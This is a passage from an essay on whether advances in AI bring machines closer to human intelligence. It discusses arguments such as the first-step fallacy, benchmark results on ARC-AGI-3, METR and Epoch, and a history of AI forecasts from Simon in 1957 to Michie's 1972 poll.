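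One of Shakeri's examples is averaging. Suppose half the guests at a party like to talk at 40 centimetres and half at 120, and engineers train a network to minimise its average squared error. If it answers 40, it is exactly right for half the guests and 80 centimetres out for the rest, so its average squared error is half of 80², or 3,200. If it answers 80, it is 40 centimetres out for everybody, and the average falls to 1,600. The network therefore learns to answer 80, which suits nobody. Shakeri acknowledges that engineers have ways round this, such as networks that give a probability for each distance. He objects that these are all just better ways of calculating, and that a system that can only calculate cannot notice when calculation is the wrong approach. A hospital program that cuts costs by refusing expensive patients does exactly what its designers asked, whereas a person in its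 place might feel that something was badly wrong. Shakeri thinks this is because people can suffer and will die, so things matter to them.

Shakeri considers the objection that brains may also work by reducing errors of prediction. He answers that a zebra does this as part of a life it can lose, whereas a network has nothing at stake beyond the error itself. The difference is real, but it is not clear that it has the consequences he claims. What a network is trained to optimise does not settle what it can do once trained. Language models trained in this way will point out that a hospital should not judge itself by cost alone, and will sometimes decline a task. Shakeri can reply that the models do not care, but he is then making only the claim about minds, like a defender of Haugeland.

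### Which objections to rules still apply

The regress of rules does not apply to a trained network, because a network does not consult rules and then have to judge how to apply them. The objections that nobody could list everything people know and that experts cannot put their skill into words don't apply either, because training requires neither such a list nor a verbal account of the skill.

Searle's argument and the arguments from caring apply exactly as before, because they are mainly about what it takes to have a mind.

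The problem of relevance applies to learning machines in a weaker form. Fjelland borrows an example from Landgrebe and Smith about how long to pause in a conversation. The right length depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner, a cocktail party or an argument among Parisian intellectuals, on the other person's standing, and on whether he has just looked at his phone. Somebody writing rules for all this would never finish. A network can learn the right length from recordings, but only to the extent that they include the details that matter, and its designers cannot be sure in advance which situations they have missed. The unit in the party example has weights for noise and friendship but none for tears, so however long it trains, it will not change the distance it leaves when the other person starts to cry.

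## Whether progress in computing is progress toward human intelligence

Neural networks now learn skills that nobody could write down, and newer networks learn more of them. Some sceptics reply that computers can keep improving without getting any closer to human intelligence, and they compare this to breeding apple trees. A breeder who keeps crossing the trees with the crispest fruit or the best resistance to disease gets better trees in each generation, but none is any closer to being something other than an apple tree.

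Others made the same point earlier. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation, called the habit of treating an early success as proof that the same path leads to the goal the "first-step fallacy". Hubert Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and concluding that if you keep going you will reach the sky. His brother Stuart said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

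In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, repeats the monkey analogy and lists the mistake first among four that make people overconfident about AI. She notes that people hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its Watson system a first step into a new era of computing, and others called GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a step toward general intelligence. In each case, she thinks, people saw a machine do something amazing in a narrow area and assumed that the whole field had advanced just as much.

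The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares deep learning to early aircraft. Only daredevils flew the aeroplanes of 1910, and engineers have since changed aeroplanes so much that no modern engine works like the early ones. Brooks expects deep learning to change just as radically. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which aeroplanes can't do however much they improve.

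### What the apple tree can and cannot prove

Written out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Each generation of computers and AI programs is better than the last at calculation.
2. Human understanding is different in kind from calculation.
3. Getting better at one kind of thing brings nobody nearer to a different kind.
4. So better computers and programs bring nobody nearer to human understanding.

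The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and the orchard analogy gives us no reason to believe it. We are sure that better apple trees will still be apple trees because we already know a lot about apple trees. Similarly, we know that Brooks's aeroplane can't reach the Moon because wings and propellers need air, and there is none on the way. For computers, a comparable reason would have to come from the regress of rules, the Chinese Room or one of the mathematical arguments, and people still dispute all of those. Anyone who accepts one of them will find the apple tree a good analogy for progress in computing. A computationalist will reply that human intelligence is itself a kind of computation, so progress in computing can be progress toward it.

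Erik Larson, a computer scientist, argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that success on narrow tasks brings general intelligence no closer. His argument concerned abduction, the logicians' term for guessing at an explanation, which people do all day. If you come home to an open kitchen window, jam on the floor and no sign of the cat, you immediately think of an explanation. It doesn't follow with certainty from what you saw, as it would in deduction, and you haven't generalised from many similar cases, as you would in induction. Larson thought that existing AI could manage only deduction and induction, that nobody knew how to program abduction, and that more data would never turn induction into abduction. According to Mind Matters' *Isn’t It Time for an Artificial Intelligence Reality Check?* (2021), he thought "human-task simulation" a better name than intelligence for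 successes such as machine translation.

This is more useful than the apple tree because we can check it. A program that made good guesses about unfamiliar situations would be evidence against Larson's claim that human understanding and computer calculation differ in kind.

Premise 3 is also doubtful, because progress on one thing can bring people nearer to another, even if nobody intended it and the two have little in common. In 2012 a network called AlexNet labelled photographs far better than earlier programs. Its designers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Training large networks takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which had been one of the main obstacles. Engineers removed that obstacle by improving graphics chips, though their aim was to make games look better.

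Speed is not always the obstacle. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times, describes Samuel Langley's attempt to fly in 1903 with $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His machine crashed. The Wrights had worked on control and kept correcting their design as they learned. Horsepower would have been a misleading measure of progress toward flight, because Langley had more of it.

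Even without these premises, we can draw the weaker conclusion that early success does not guarantee later success, because a serious problem may arise later. This holds whether or not understanding is computation, and it applies as much in 2026 as it did in the 1960s. One example of a promising start that stalled is enough to prove it, and AI has several.

But a first step can still be evidence. A project that needs ten things to go right is more likely to succeed once three of them have. Before 2012, it was reasonable to doubt that neural networks would ever recognise objects in photographs, translate ordinary prose or write a working program. Each success removed one reason for doubt but left the others. People who conclude that these successes tell us nothing, because they prove nothing, are making a stronger claim that needs its own argument.

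### What breeders and engineers select

Biology also poses a problem for the apple tree comparison. Apple trees and their breeders both descend, through selection among small inherited changes, from a single cell that lived more than a billion years ago and understood nothing. No parent ever had a child of a completely different kind, but enough small differences in the right direction eventually produced a creature that could breed apples. Stuart Dreyfus's monkey comparison is weaker still, because relatives of tree-climbing primates did land on the Moon, though by means other than climbing.

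So the final generation may be very different from the first even if each generation is much like the one before it. The orchard stays an orchard because breeders select its trees for fruit, whereas a better brain helped our own ancestors find food, avoid being eaten and get along with one another.

A sceptic can answer that evolution changed the materials as well as their arrangement, producing new proteins and new kinds of cell, whereas all digital computer programs are built from the same few operations. If understanding is not a matter of running any program, selecting among programs will not find it. That inference is correct, but it relies on premise 2 again. The evolutionary case shows that small steps are not in themselves an obstacle, but it does not settle whether such steps can produce understanding in computers.

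Developers select language models for predicting text, and then for giving answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Neither process selects directly for understanding, but training for one thing often produces another. The Othello network developed a record of the board because such a record is very useful for predicting moves. If understanding helps with prediction, training for prediction may favour understanding too. It may also favour any shortcut that works equally well on the training examples.

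According to The Korea Times, AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which all have plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right and wrong answers. It has done much less where results arrive slowly or are hard to interpret, as in curing cancer. We should expect roughly this pattern if AI gets better at whatever its developers can score.

Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* argues that the difference is one of kind. It separates objective intelligence, for problems like finding the cube root of 38,126, from subjective intelligence, for problems like how to live a good life. It claims that the two are unrelated, that only the first can be trained, and that AI lacks the second as much now as it did in 2022. The evidence is largely that the models write flawless grammar and lifeless prose, which many readers will recognise. The claim about training seems wrong, however,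 because people do get better at living and at writing, usually through slow and confusing feedback. Developers also already train models on people's preferences between two replies, which is a crude lesson in taste. This may teach taste badly, but that wouldn't show that taste can't be taught.

### A test made of unfamiliar games

Testing whether a system can deal with something new requires something it has not seen, which used to be easy to find. In 2021 Mitchell described a program that played an Atari game brilliantly but had to learn it again when somebody moved the paddle up by a few pixels. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she was asked whether machines still could not transfer their skill. She said she no longer knew how to talk about transfer when a model has been "trained on everything", especially in mathematics, where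 so much of what people know is on the internet.

The AI researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI tests in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a measure of generalising from a few examples. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links each pair and apply it to a new grid. For example, the scattered squares in each left-hand grid might drop to the bottom in the right-hand one. The puzzles need only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry, so having read a great deal should not help much. In the 2025 competition on the second version, 1,455 teams entered and the best scored 24 per cent. The year's main idea was a loop that writes a program for one puzzle and repeatedly improves it, which is a small case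 of selection.

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the static puzzles with simple turn-based games that have no instructions. The player sees a grid, makes a move and sees what changes. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. People can solve every game in the set. The score also depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people, so trying moves until something works earns little.

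When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent, as later rescored. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model receives at each turn.

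The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it keeps. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it grows long. Extra thinking raised Astra's score with the standard harness from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.4 per cent at medium effort.

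OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had done this itself, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7 against 7.8. That comparison is the right one for measuring progress from one model to the next, but 99.9 seems a reasonable figure for what a machine can do at all, since the human players were allowed to remember the games.

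Either figure counts against Larson's premise. Working out what a coloured bar means from three moves, with no instructions, looks very much like abduction. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. A trained network succeeded by writing rules, after many years in which people could not write enough of them.

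The games are still tiny worlds, in which everything relevant is on the screen and a mistake wastes only a few moves. The kitchen with the jam on the floor contains many more things that might matter. ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not claim that Astra has it.

### Two broader measures

One test can mislead, so researchers have built measures that combine many. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses time. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes. If a task takes a person t minutes, the model's chance of success is roughly

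P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent. Take a model with a horizon of 60 minutes, and let b be 1. It would succeed at 80 per cent of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and at 20 per cent of those that take four hours. The horizon has nothing to do with how long the model itself runs.

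In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and roughly three hours for GPT-5, from 2025. But METR has too few very long tasks to track further progress well, and in May 2026 it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

A more serious limit is that METR's tasks need clear goals and usually automatic scoring, and AI does best on tasks of this kind. In 2025 METR looked more closely at 18 software tasks. A model's code passed the automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was good enough to use without further work. A model with a three-hour horizon therefore does not necessarily have the ability to do three hours of someone's job. Mitchell makes the related complaint that people treat a job as a string of separate tasks, so that a model which passes the bar exam seems ready to be a lawyer.

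The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with a different problem. Tests wear out. Once every good model scores 95 per cent, a test cannot tell them apart, and a harder one may have no scores for the older models. Epoch therefore fits all the results together, giving each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

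On an imaginary test with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27 per cent and a model at 150, 73 per cent. Models that never took the same test can then be placed on one scale if enough other models link them. Epoch fixed the scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026.

The index shows that models are improving at whatever the tests have in common. It doesn't define a human level, so a value of 167 doesn't show how far models are from one. Its rise also doesn't refute the apple-tree argument, because a breeder could combine sweetness, crispness and yield into an index of apple quality that would also rise every decade.

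Newer models have scored higher still. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads another combined index, from the company Artificial Analysis, with 65 points. But Zvi, in *AI #197*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful, and kept mostly using a rival model. He also describes OpenAI's proposal to track progress by perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is about what comes next in a text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is hard to argue about, but it is also exactly what developers train a model to reduce, so it measures the target of training more directly than the other measures do.

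### Right answers reached in other ways

Mitchell's main objection to such scores, in her interview with Quanta Magazine, is that they can rise without any gain in competence. A student who has memorised a solution will reproduce it in the exam but fail if the teacher changes the problem slightly. Her favourite cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. Many scientists believed he could count, but he failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who did not know the answer. Hans had been watching people's faces for an unconscious signal that he had reached the right number.

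A good control can expose a machine's mistaken success in the same way. One AI system seemed to reason well about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers gave it the questions without the diagrams, it still answered correctly because something in the wording gave the answers away.

Mitchell has run controls like this herself. Yin's notes on one of her talks describe a test with strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? A study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), found that GPT-3 did better on such questions than undergraduates. Mitchell's group then changed the alphabet, for instance by swapping two letters or using unfamiliar symbols. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. The UCLA researchers replied that the altered puzzles also require careful counting along a strange alphabet, which language models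 were bad at, and that GPT-4 did about as well as people once it could write and run code to count. The models' lower scores may therefore have come from poor counting rather than poor analogical reasoning.

Another of her experiments used 480 simplified ARC puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. The OpenAI model o3 often produced the right grid from a rule that no person would think of. A computer receives each colour as a number, and some of o3's rules used those numbers. If the biggest shape survives in every example and also has the highest-numbered colour, the rule "keep the highest number" gives the right answers without any reference to size.

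This criticism mixes two complaints, that o3's rules are unreliable and that they are not the rules people would use. If o3's rule fails when somebody recolours the shapes, then o3 has not solved the puzzle, and its score was too high. But a strange rule that keeps working however the shapes change is a good solution, just as aeroplanes fly well without flapping their wings. Mitchell calls AI an "alien" intelligence, and that may be right, but an alien intelligence could be very competent. It would be closer to people in what it can do, though not in how it does it.

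She also asks whether machines that outdo mathematicians would be on their way to doing everything else, or whether their success would lead to little outside mathematics, as Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov led to little outside chess. Deep Blue is a fair example, since people had built in its knowledge of chess by hand. With later game-playing programs, the method of learning carried over to other games. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a reply to Mitchell's paper, points out how quickly DeepMind got from AlphaGo to MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules.

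The same reply agrees that the first-step fallacy is real but argues that GPT-3 was already a little general. If a chess program has 0.001 per cent of general intelligence and GPT-3 has 1 per cent, then on a logarithmic scale GPT-3 is closer to 100 per cent than to the chess program, because it is 1,000 times above the chess program and 100 times below full general intelligence. The percentages are guesses, and on a linear scale GPT-3 would be much closer to the chess program.

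### Findings that would count for each side

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems that stand between current systems and general AI: planning at several levels, learning continually, learning from video, learning from little data, generalising, and being reliable. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. For generalising, this is very hard to reconcile with the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3. The claim is more plausible for continual learning, because a model that has mastered a game with the help of its notes normally has the same weights afterwards and would have to start again without the notes. Learning from little data also remains a weakness. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while developers train large models on trillions.

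Both sides can cite the history of ARC. Models have caught up on test after test, taking six months on the latest. But the leading models also started near zero on each new version, although ordinary people could do the puzzles straight away, and a system approaching human flexibility should need less and less time to catch up. However, ARC Prize designs each version to expose what current models cannot do, so models would be expected to score low at first even if they were approaching human flexibility.

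A fairer test would use tasks that people chose without first looking at what models get wrong, and would count only a model's first attempt. If first attempts improved year after year on many kinds of task, that would be strong evidence of progress toward human abilities. The apple-tree view would gain support if first attempts stayed poor and scores rose only after months of further training, or if newer models' scores still fell sharply when someone changed an alphabet or a colour in the task.

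It would also gain support if, after years of effort and money spent on other tasks, AI were still strong only where answers can be checked quickly. It would be weakened if a model worked in an office, received the same vague and late feedback as people there, and was noticeably better at the work by its second month. Even then, people who hold premise 2 for Searle's reasons could keep their view, because he argues that a system can behave as if it understands without understanding anything.

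## Predictions from 1957 to 2015, and what happened

People can argue for a long time about what a rising test score means. Old forecasts are easier to judge, because many of them came with a date that has passed. The most famous come from a speech that Herbert Simon gave on 14 November 1957, at a banquet for operations researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations make decisions. He had written it with Allen Newell. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

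1. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show why Simon and Newell were so confident. Computers could already solve well-structured problems, those with a numerical goal and a known method for finding the answer. Most of the problems managers face lack this structure. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy needs an answer in words, and the quality of a school system is hard to measure in numbers. Simon and Newell thought that people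 handle such problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and that computers had begun to do the same. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". One program could tell the letter A from the letter O, and another proved theorems in logic.

*Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* offered forecasters the rule "Never make negative predictions." The rule is shrewd because a prediction that no machine will ever do something can never be proved right, and a single machine can prove it wrong. If a forecaster predicts that a machine will do something by 1967 and it doesn't, he can still say in 1968 that it will do it later.

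### Chess

When Simon spoke, computers could barely play chess. A program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board, and one at IBM had played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. The program that Newell and Simon wrote with Cliff Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Dreyfus recounted this in 1965 and remarked that no program could yet play even amateur chess and that Simon's deadline was two years away.

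Dreyfus also accused Simon of hiding the difficulties, and said that a 1962 article by Simon gave the impression that a champion program was nearly ready. Papert read the article and found that it tested how well a set of rules helped people find winning combinations, and was not about computers. Four months later Simon, Newell and Shaw published a paper that called the existing programs mediocre, and Dreyfus himself quoted it. Simon seems to have been honest about the programs, though he was badly wrong about the date.

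In 1967, Richard Greenblatt's chess program, MacHack, beat Dreyfus. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's earlier remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that the remark had described the programs of 1965 and was not a prediction. That is a fair reading of the remark, but he had also predicted that digital computers would make little headway in a group of activities that included chess.

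David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, made a more accurate prediction. In 1968 he bet John McCarthy and Donald Michie, two leading AI researchers, that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 he played one of the strongest programs of the day and won 3½ to 1½. He lost all four games to a forerunner of Deep Blue in 1989, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, forty years after Simon's speech.

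By then it was clear that many people had misjudged what chess requires. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes a history of the field according to which the first AI researchers believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted that progress would be quick, similarly guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Deep Blue fulfilled Simon's prediction but could only play chess, which removed much of the reason for caring about the prediction.

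### Theorems

Early hopes for machine mathematics rested partly on a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter of IBM. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby announced that the program had found a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for two thousand years.

In triangle ABC, sides AB and AC are the same length. The usual school proof uses a line down the middle. The other proof compares the triangle with its mirror image, ACB. Side AB of the first matches side AC of the second, AC matches AB, and both have the same angle at A. So the triangles are congruent (the same in shape and size), and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

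Dreyfus pointed out that this proof goes back to Pappus of Alexandria, around AD 300. Papert added that a machine was not the first to rediscover it either. At a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, Marvin Minsky had proposed some rules for proving theorems in geometry, and people found the proof by working through the rules by hand. As the story spread, people began to describe the rules as a program, and then to say that a computer had invented the proof. Gelernter later wrote a program that used Minsky's rules, and it proved theorems that would have challenged a good school pupil. In 1960 he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years' time, but three years later they were not doing so.

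In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved an important theorem with a computer's help, that four colours are enough for any map. But they had planned the proof, and the computer worked through nearly 2,000 cases for them. A computer found a proof that had eluded good mathematicians in October 1996. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had written down three equations and asked whether all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", follows from them. Two of the equations mean that order and grouping make no difference to "or". The third is

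not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x.

William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, searched for about eight days and found a proof that it does follow. The proof was new and mathematicians could check it, but whether it was important enough to fulfill Simon's prediction is debatable.

Language models have since gone much further. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and a proving program called Aristotle settled one of the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem was minor, but the answer is secure because the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Larger but less secure claims followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include Lean proofs, but OpenAI says that the results without them could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have not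 had time to check most of the work. Even with a Lean proof, someone must confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. If even a few of the larger results hold up, Simon's prediction will have come true by almost anyone's standard, nearly sixty years after his deadline.

### Music and psychology

Simon did not say which critics he had in mind. He said in 1957 that a computer at the University of Illinois was composing music using the counterpoint of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina, and that a competent judge had found the result aesthetically interesting.

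In 1979 Hofstadter set a much higher standard, writing that a program able to compose like Chopin or Bach would have to wander the world and feel its way through life. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, an imitation by David Cope's program EMI, and an imitation by a professor of music. The audience thought EMI's piece was the real Bach and the professor's was the computer's. Hofstadter admitted that the program troubled him.

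Fooling an audience does not show that the music has aesthetic value of its own. EMI recombined patterns from Bach's scores, so a critic could enjoy the piece and give Bach the credit. Simon's prediction either came true about thirty years late or is still open, depending on how much credit critics give EMI.

The forecast about psychology is just as hard to score. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon's view that a program which simulates human thought is a psychological theory, just as a set of equations can be a theory in physics. They report that psychologists and mathematicians criticised the speech heavily. By 1967, when Ulric Neisser published the textbook *Cognitive Psychology*, researchers commonly described memory and attention in terms of information that people store, code and retrieve. If we count "short-term memory holds only a few items" as a qualitative statement about a program,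 Simon was right about much of the study of thinking, but not about most theories in psychology. Theories of personality or of a child's attachment to its mother did not look like programs in 1967, and they mostly don't now.

Simon himself called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange with the subject line *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons, and added that some people never seem to learn. His record is good if we ask only what computers would eventually do. But he predicted that each item would happen "within ten years", and Deep Blue came long after that deadline.

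### Translation

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated some sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Leon Dostert of Georgetown predicted that in five years, perhaps three, machines might be translating between several languages in important fields. According to Dreyfus, five American government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation research over the next decade.

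In a 1960 report, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel recalled that researchers had solved many problems in the first year and felt that a working system was close. But these were the easy problems, and the few that remained were very hard. He argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, not just a long way off. His proof was the sentence about the toy box in the pen, which nobody can translate without knowing something about the world. He dismissed the idea of giving the machine a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary as "utterly chimerical", and recommended that machines and human editors share the work.

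In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the American government, reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". Its chairman was John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs. In a public discussion in 1961, McCarthy had told Pierce that Pierce's picture of computers was "almost completely false", and Pierce had replied that he was not at all converted. According to the textbook by Russell and Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects after the report.

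Machine translation is now an everyday tool, though publishers still pay people to translate novels. In 2018 researchers at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Samuel Läubli and colleagues soon found that judges preferred the human versions more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read single sentences. Language models have since improved on such systems, partly because they can take in the whole document. Tom Kocmi and colleagues subtitled their report on a 2024 international competition *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*.

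Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs to know about the world as well as about words, and for decades his advice to combine machines with editors was the best available. But he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write that knowledge down in an encyclopedia, whereas language models learned what they needed, including facts about boxes and pens, from ordinary text.

### General forecasts

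Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when a book of his essays appeared, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He thinks its reputation is exaggerated, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

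This softens the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times faster than a person and digs twice as fast. While machines are scarce, it is more productive to use them for the accounts and leave the digging to people, who have what economists call a comparative advantage in digging. So Simon could consistently think that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still have jobs. By 1980 machines were far from able to do every job.

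I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, forecast machines that would design better machines and so set off an explosion of progress. Muehlhauser followed his estimates through four publications:

| Year of forecast | Good's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1959 | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (so between about 1972 and 1989) |
| 1962 | 1978, at a cost of roughly $50 million to $5 billion |
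| 1965 | more likely than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | 1994, give or take ten years |

All four forecasts failed, although Good was more careful than most forecasters. He gave a range, and in 1959 he made it conditional on the machine arriving within a hundred years, which he thought was only more likely than not. But over the eleven years from 1959 to 1970, he postponed his central date by fifteen years.

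Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". They had not done so when he died in January 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is about thirty years, that meant by 1997, when the most impressive AI program in the world could only play chess.

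In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine making a bolder prediction, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied it at once and wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said that the quotation was "made up". There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could travel about the Moon for months without help. One of Shakey's developers complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, still lists the quotation as one of Minsky's failures, but it is safer to judge him by what he published.

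In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on hardware. He estimated that the brain does about ten trillion operations a second, scaling up from an estimate for the retina, which he compared with image-processing programs. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both came early. Virginia Tech built such a supercomputer for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a graphics card with that speed cost about $700. But no computer had humanlike abilities by 2010, so speed was not all that was missing. Moravec was right that speed mattered, though, since neural networks became widely successful once fast graphics cards were cheap.

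Some prominent people in and around the field expected much less. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single component had an easily described task. This fairly describes a neural network, except that today's networks run on ordinary digital hardware. In 1963 he wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two. He thought machines cleverer than people were a distant worry that might never arise. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group expected machines to do little significant military thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed about fifteen years in which people and computers would work best as partners, but added that it might be ten or five hundred.

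### Lighthill and the funding cuts

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the government body that funded scientific research. He thought computers were useful for automating particular tasks and for modelling the brain, but that the attempt to connect these two uses by building general-purpose robots had disappointed nearly everybody. He wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each further step a program has to consider. One history says that the government then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. American military funding for AI also fell at about this time.

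Histories often call the following years the first "AI winter", though Muehlhauser found that they disagree about its dates. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, described roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom times. The money went to expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow task. By 1986 one of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring customers' computer orders. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about products like this, not general intelligence. The excitement also made senior researchers nervous, and at a meeting in 1984 they introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn of what would follow if people kept promising too much.

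The funding cuts make it harder to judge the sceptics' predictions. If a committee reports that a line of research has no prospects and funders then stop paying for it, slow progress afterwards is weak evidence that the committee was right. According to Russell and Norvig, funding for neural networks, the approach that eventually worked, dwindled to almost nothing after Minsky and Papert's 1969 book. More money might not have helped much with the computers of the 1970s, but there is no way to test that now.

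### How typical the famous forecasts were

Not everyone in early AI expected thinking machines within twenty years. The best evidence is a 1972 poll that Donald Michie published the following year. He reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or near the field, on when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 per cent chose twenty years or less, 32 per cent between twenty and fifty, and 42 per cent more than fifty. Only the last group's forecast had not clearly failed when the fifty years ran out in 2022.

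AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the paper explains little about how the respondents were chosen or questioned. Still, they greatly outnumber the forecasters who are usually quoted. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 answers in the poll, against only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of AI forecasts. The poll is also useful because people who expect a breakthrough soon have more reason to publish a date than people who don't expect one in their lifetimes. But it was taken after ALPAC and several years of disappointment, so it can't show how the same people would have answered in 1960.

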